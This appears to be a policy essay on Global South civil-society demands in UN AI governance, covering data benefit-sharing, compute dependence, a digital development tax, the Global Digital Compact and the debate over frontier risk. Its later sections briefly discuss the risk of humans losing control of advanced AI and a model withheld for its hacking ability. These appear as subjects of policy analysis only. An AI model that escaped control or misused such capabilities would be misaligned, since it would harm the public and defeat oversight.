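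The Forum's 2023 paper does include safeguards. Besides the right to encryption, it proposes "no-go areas" where nobody may trade in data, a right for communities to manage their own data, and data protection regulators separate from the bodies that run common data pools. Gurumurthy adds a right for communities to opt out of datasets. These safeguards would protect people well in a country with independent courts. Elsewhere, much depends on whether the people or the state is sovereign over data, and the paper asserts both the "sovereign right of peoples and communities" over data and the policy autonomy of all nation-states.

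### Whether access to AI is enough

The argument about computing power starts from the difference between using AI and being able to build it. The Compact's drafts proposed to help developing countries mainly by adapting existing models to local data. IT for Change thought this would be useful in the short run but would leave the South a permanent customer. Bot Populi cites a Meta translation model that covered 200 languages, 54 of them African. Local groups such as Ghana NLP and Lesan outperformed it in languages including Amharic and Twi, but Meta's announcement drove investment away from local businesses.

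A clearer example came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For nearly three weeks, no customer in Nairobi or São Paulo could use them, and none had any say in the decision. The practical harm was probably small, since Anthropic had released its newest models only days before and older ones remained available. But the order showed that one government can switch off a service that people in other countries use. The joint statement came out two days after the models returned and did not mention the order.

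Public compute would only partly solve this. A publicly owned data centre in Kenya would still need advanced chips, most of them from American designers such as Nvidia, and US export controls cover chips as well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

Open-weight models are a cheaper form of insurance. Anyone can download their trained parameters, and no government can recall a copy already on a local server. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the leading one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in cybersecurity is six to seven months. It also estimates, in *AI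 is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year.

All this weakens the case for an international laboratory to build a rival to the leading models, since ministries can download free models that are nearly as good. But the dependence that the joint statement describes remains, because the largest open models need expensive servers, which many users rent from the same few cloud companies, and developers can stop publishing their models. As AI becomes more efficient, a small public data centre can do more each year with the same machines. The groups therefore have a stronger case for public computers that run and adapt models than for a public effort to build leading ones.

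### Who would pay

The Global Digital Justice Forum's main financial proposal is a digital development tax, an idea that IT for Change credits to the UN Secretary-General. Under the 2023 version, dominant digital companies would pay according to their market share, and internet registries would pay fees on domain-name sales. In its *Statement to the Co-Facilitators of the Global Digital Compact Process* (2024), the Forum said the money should go into a democratically governed Digital Solidarity Fund for public digital infrastructure in developing countries. During the 2025 WSIS review, it again asked for a global pool of corporate levies.

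The UN cannot tax anyone, so governments would have to collect the money, and the US government punishes those that try. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Aid, the groups' other source of public money, is shrinking. The United States dismantled its aid agency in 2025, and several European governments have cut their aid budgets. In May 2026 the Global Digital Justice Forum acknowledged that the crisis in public development finance was an obstacle. It still saw no substitute for public money, because private investors avoid the risky, low-return projects that basic infrastructure requires.

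The groups would spend part of the money on a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have financed since 1954. They propose a network of research centres with a central hub, open to researchers and innovators from developing countries. CERN shows that governments can share very expensive equipment for decades, but no company competes with it in particle research, and its machines stay useful far longer than AI chips. The network would suit the Forum's other preference, for "frugal" AI, meaning smaller models that use fewer resources and that local people help design. It would be less suited to training very large models, which usually requires thousands of chips working closely together.

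The sums under discussion at the UN have grown. In May 2024, revision 1 of the UN's Compact proposed launching an AI fund in 2025 with $100 million. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggested an initial $1–3 billion. António Guterres then told a summit in New Delhi that "our target is $3 billion", UN Geneva (2026) reported. Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is roughly 300 times the UN target, although the company's commitments are spread over years and depend on revenue it has yet to earn. A $3 billion fund could pay for training, datasets and modest computers in dozens of countries, but it could not enable any of them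 to compete with companies spending on that scale.

Figures that IT for Change cites support APC's view that basic digital equality should come before an AI fund. In 2023 about 5% of the world's people had no mobile broadband coverage, and another 38% had coverage but did not use it, often because of the price. People who cannot afford mobile data can make little use of a language model. The UN's plan would start with the countries that have the least AI capacity, where APC's objection is strongest because electricity and connections are unreliable. Countries with established universities and technology companies could do more with public compute, but the plan would give them less money.

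### What governments agreed to

The adopted Compact takes up each of these subjects in some form.

| Subject | What the groups wanted | What the Compact contains |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration, paragraph 8(f) | An end to AI monopolies | A principle that inclusion requires "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power" |
| Data flows, paragraphs 46–47 | Binding global rules and freedom for each state to choose its own approach | A promise to help data "flow with trust", and consultations by 2030 |
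| Benefits of data, paragraph 48 | A mechanism like the Nagoya Protocol | A working group that may consider "sharing the benefits of data" |
| AI capacity, paragraphs 60–63 | A compulsory tax and public finance | Partnerships, and a request for "innovative voluntary financing options" |

The groups gained a little on data during the negotiations. The final text mentions sharing the benefits of data in the mandate for talks on data governance, which the May 2024 draft did not. Negotiators also added that data should flow "to mutual benefit" and in line with applicable law, which leaves room for national rules. The text became weaker on funding, as negotiators dropped the $100 million fund and left only a request for the Secretary-General to study the options.

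Paragraph 48 led to the working group on data governance, under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD). The group has 27 states and 27 other members, with equal numbers from business and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. Draft terms of reference from CSTD (2025) called for detailed proposals on "equitable benefit-sharing mechanisms". Members set the draft aside in May 2025 and agreed in July on terms that simply refer back to paragraph 48. The United States argued that data governance belongs at the national level, consistent with state sovereignty, and that the working group should avoid universal principles. Civil society groups use similar language, but the US government was using it to resist the international rules that those groups want.

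The working group has since produced a first draft of its progress report. As quoted in a brief by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, the draft lists the "provenance" of data among the things AI depends on. Better records of where data come from would help with benefit sharing, which is impossible if nobody knows whose data a company used. UNCTAD scheduled the group's seventh meeting for 8 and 9 September 2026 to prepare the report for the General Assembly session that opened that month. If members disagree, the chair can set out both sides in a note, so the report could describe the dispute over benefit sharing without resolving it.

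The AI fund has moved further from the groups' proposal as its target has grown. The Secretary-General's 2025 report suggests a "donation-based rather than taxation-based" approach, in which technology platforms would give between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Its chief precedent is the charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency. In France, which has provided much of that money, the charge is a compulsory tax, so the example supports the Forum's proposal better than the UN's. After submitting the report, Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026, announced consultations on a Global Fund for AI Capacity Development in a speech. The UN's tracker for the Compact, *Objective 5.9*, marks the milestone on AI financing as "completed" because he had delivered the report.

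## Does attention to frontier risk push development and environmental justice aside?

The groups say governments have done so little about AI's material base because frontier risk has taken up their attention. Frontier risk is the danger that the most capable AI models will cause very large harm, through misuse or because people lose control of them. In its 2023 paper on the Compact, the Global Digital Justice Forum complained that "an unhelpful long-termism" guided the mapping of AI's risks. The Forum wrote that the resulting talk of "ethical AI" might be useful but could not address the "here-and-now damage" from concentrated economic and political power.

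Third World Network made a fuller case a year later in *AI*, an editorial in its magazine, Third World Resurgence. The editorial discusses a May 2023 Center for AI Safety statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of leading AI companies signed the statement, and the editors wondered whether conscience was their only reason. They wrote that dealing with present harms would bring regulation, scrutiny and expense that the industry does not want, while doomsday scenarios divert attention from those harms and obscure who controls the technology. In March 2024, IT for Change asked the AI advisory body to widen its notion of risk and to count concentrated control of AI among the largest risks.

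Some European allies went further. AlgorithmWatch, based in Berlin and Zurich, told the advisory body in *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024) that talk of an "existential threat" could legitimise present harms for the sake of a greater future good.

This argument holds only if attention and policy capacity are limited, frontier risk has taken up much of both, and present harms have received less as a result. The separate charge that attention to frontier risk suits the AI industry could be true even if that attention had displaced nothing.

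### Whether people can worry about both

The best experimental evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Across the three studies, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

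Headlines about catastrophe led people to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first study, people who read these headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second study, however, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest study did not reproduce this result.

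Extinction also seems a poor subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

All this is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary people forget present harms. But a survey respondent can rate both worries highly without choosing between them, while a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions, and a small country's foreign ministry may have only one official who follows AI. Public concern is therefore a poor guide to how much time diplomats give each issue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention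 as an open question.

### What governments put on the agenda

The complaint fits the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government said it would focus on misuse and loss of control and invite only about 100 participants. The programme had four sessions on risk. Three dealt with misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control, and the fourth covered elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality together. No session dealt with the environment. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it focused on speculative risks.

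British officials answered that existing international processes were the best place to address wider social risks, and that the summit should not duplicate them. A division of labour is sensible in principle, but the examples they gave were the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. None is a UN body, and most Southern governments belonged to none of them.

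At the UN, where the groups have concentrated their efforts, the complaint fits badly.

| | Main subjects | Catastrophic risk | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Misuse, capability leaps, loss of control, effects on society | Three of the four risk sessions | No session |
| Compact, paragraphs 50–63, 2024 | Development, capacity-building, new UN institutions | Not named | A promise on "potential" impacts |
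| Global Dialogue, 2026 | Opportunities, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, human rights | No theme of its own | No theme of its own |

Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* records that even the Dialogue's theme on safe AI had the subtitle "interoperability and compatibility of approaches". Afterwards the co-chairs listed four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page summarises as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially children's) and the need for cooperation. Neither catastrophic risk nor environmental harm is among them.

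Capacity-building has been a bigger rival for attention at the UN than frontier risk. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the Dialogue, while most other groups ranked safety first. The published ranking does not separate North from South, but the South Centre also emphasised finance and capacity-building in its statement to the meeting.

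The groups usually mention development and environmental justice together, but the UN has given them unequal attention. Development has dominated its discussion of AI, although funding has not matched that attention. Environmental justice has been marginal, probably in part because many Southern governments want more data centres, which need more power and water.

### Why present harms get so little attention

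Governments have neglected these harms. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that only 27% had policy frameworks on AI's environmental effects, most of them non-binding. About 29% had frameworks to protect workers. Safety and security was one of the fastest-growing areas of policy, which gives the groups' argument some support, though much of that policy concerned technical safeguards. But 53% of countries had frameworks on AI literacy, and the same share had frameworks on retraining workers. Governments seem to prefer teaching people about AI to regulating the companies that make it, and fear of extinction does little to explain that preference.

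In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, suggests that one reason Southern governments in particular write so few binding rules is that they lack bargaining power, because they have to regulate technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace. This is close to the groups' own argument about dependence, and it would hold even without any attention to frontier risk.

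The institutions that governments created after Bletchley offer the groups better evidence. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, point out that the new AI safety institutes, with average budgets of about $10 million, study frontier models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use. They found fewer than twenty audits and assessments of AI systems in the South published over the past decade. Their own organisation, Eticas, audited a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for risk and found that the system had missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it.

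Galdon Clavell and Magaard sell audits, so they have an interest in the demand for them. In their view, audits are scarce because nobody with influence over these systems requires or pays for them, and they don't blame attention to frontier risk. Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI by 2028, with less than 0.5% of it for oversight and governance. The safety institutes' budgets are tiny compared with what governments spend promoting AI.

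In its response to the advisory body, AlgorithmWatch also objected to the body's optimism about AI, as strongly as to its fears. It called the impression that AI could solve poverty or hunger a "dangerous distraction" from their causes. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2024) finds a "visibility gap" between documented harms and the hypothetical ones that influential governance initiatives discuss, and attributes it to power, private interests and geopolitics. These would probably keep mines and labelling contracts off the agenda even if the hypothetical risks were dropped from it.

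The summits since Bletchley provide a rough test, because they moved away from frontier risk. The Paris summit launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit gave much more attention to development a year later. If frontier risk had been the main obstacle, governments should have found it easier to agree on AI's material base. But at the Environment Assembly in Nairobi in December 2025, they removed the references to AI's water and energy consumption. The three governments reported as opposing the life-cycle wording were all from large oil-producing countries, so economic interests explain that result better than attention to frontier risk does.

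### Whether the framing serves AI companies

AI companies can gain from talking about extreme risks because it makes their products sound powerful and keeps the debate on future models instead of their current business. Licensing rules for advanced AI could also keep out smaller competitors. In its May 2026 submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum wrote that a "pro-industry approach" tended to dominate debates on safety, and that these debates were not tied to binding standards.

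But people outside the companies also signed the 2023 statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Companies have been more willing to discuss frontier risk than to accept binding rules on it. The Forum's narrower complaint about voluntary commitments is therefore more convincing than the suggestion that the risk is a marketing device.

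A speaker's motive has no bearing on whether a warning is true. A firm that sells flood defences profits from flood warnings, but those warnings may still be correct. The executives' interests are a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share them.

### The case for taking frontier risk first

Some of that evidence now comes from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region. In July 2026 the panel warned that there was no guarantee that increasingly capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). Tanner and colleagues add that the panel found AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

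"Long-termism" usually refers to the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, so the word does not describe concern about what current AI models can do. Hacking is the clearest example of such a concern. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at attacking software than earlier models, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

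Countries with weak defences have the most to lose. In 2022, well before such models existed, criminals disabled computer systems at Costa Rica's finance ministry and public health service, and the president declared a national emergency. Ministries and hospitals with old software and few security staff would struggle against attackers equipped with stronger AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) makes a similar point about disinformation, citing Kenya's experience and expecting much more serious consequences in the South. It does not dismiss the risk of extinction, but questions whether it should rank as the most important. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) treats catastrophic risk as something Southern governments can influence, partly through the diplomatic roles they already play on other global problems.

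People who put frontier risk first also deny that the two sets of concerns compete. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi's results in support. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues for a stronger link. It says that the social and political harms of today's AI can make other existential risks worse, which would make work on present harms a form of safety work too.

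The Mythos case supports both sides. The danger was real enough to justify holding the model back, but a single company decided which organisations could repair their systems first. IT for Change's request to count concentrated control among the largest risks looks stronger after that decision than it did in 2024.

### What the groups now ask for on safety

The groups' complaint about long-termism is misleading on its own, because they also want action on catastrophic risk. In the same part of its 2023 paper, the Global Digital Justice Forum called the military misuse of AI "a real threat" and asked for binding rules on autonomous weapons and a global ban on non-human control of nuclear launches. The Global Dialogue cannot take up these demands because it covers only non-military AI.

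By May 2026 the Forum was citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as proof that evidence of AI's harms was growing rapidly. The countries that met at Bletchley mandated this series of reports (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), so the Forum was relying on a product of the summit that many campaigners had criticised. The report makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian Government, *International AI safety report 2026* page), so the Forum's demand for mandatory assessments and audits instead of voluntary commitments was its own. The Forum also endorsed the UN human rights office's call for immediate moratoria on high-risk systems.

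Many people who worry about frontier models want compulsory assessments too, but the submission has a different emphasis. It discusses deepfakes, violence against women and the AI supply chain, and does not mention loss of control or biological weapons. The Forum did name "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as one of its four priorities for urgent action, alongside capacity-building, human rights and AI's wider social implications.

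### Whether precaution supports limits on frontier models

In 2023 the Forum wanted the precautionary principle to guide the research and deployment of AI "in all sectors", and in 2026 it asked the Dialogue to adopt a precautionary approach as the baseline. The principle comes from environmental law. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. Stricter versions require anyone proposing an activity to show that it is safe before going ahead. The Forum's demand for assessment before release is closer to these stricter versions.

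Environmental lawyers distinguish precaution from prevention, which deals with known harms. Low pay for data labellers and polluted rivers near mines are known harms, so governments don't need the precautionary principle to act on them. The principle matters most when a danger is grave, uncertain and hard to reverse. Loss of control over an advanced AI system fits that description better than most of the harms on the groups' list.

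This is a problem for anyone who invokes precaution but dismisses frontier risk as speculative. AlgorithmWatch, for instance, wanted major work on "yet unknowable harms" to wait until existing problems had been dealt with, which is the kind of delay the precautionary principle is meant to prevent. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay prompted by a *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI doomsday, reasons much as the principle does that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The UN panel gave another reason for precaution, warning that it may be too late to act by the time evidence about AI is clear.

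The principle therefore supports limits on frontier models. The Forum's 2023 version covers research, so it would apply before release, when someone could already steal a model or its developer could misuse it. But the Forum has not said so explicitly. Its 2023 paper tied assessments to "specific uses of AI", and a general-purpose model has no specific use during training. The EU addressed this problem by adding separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it identifies partly by the computing power used in training.

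Precaution also has drawbacks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that a strict version of the principle would forbid every option, including doing nothing, because delay can cause harm. Patients at a clinic without a radiologist may die while it waits for an approved diagnostic tool. If governments required full assessments in every sector, Google could afford them much more easily than the small developers of African-language tools that the groups want to protect.

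The conflict is sharpest over open-weight models. Nobody can withdraw them once they are released, which protects countries that depend on foreign AI from losing access, but also makes the models dangerous if they turn out to be good at hacking. The Forum wants both precaution and open models. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would exempt most of the models a ministry or a small company needs, but it could block the best open ones.
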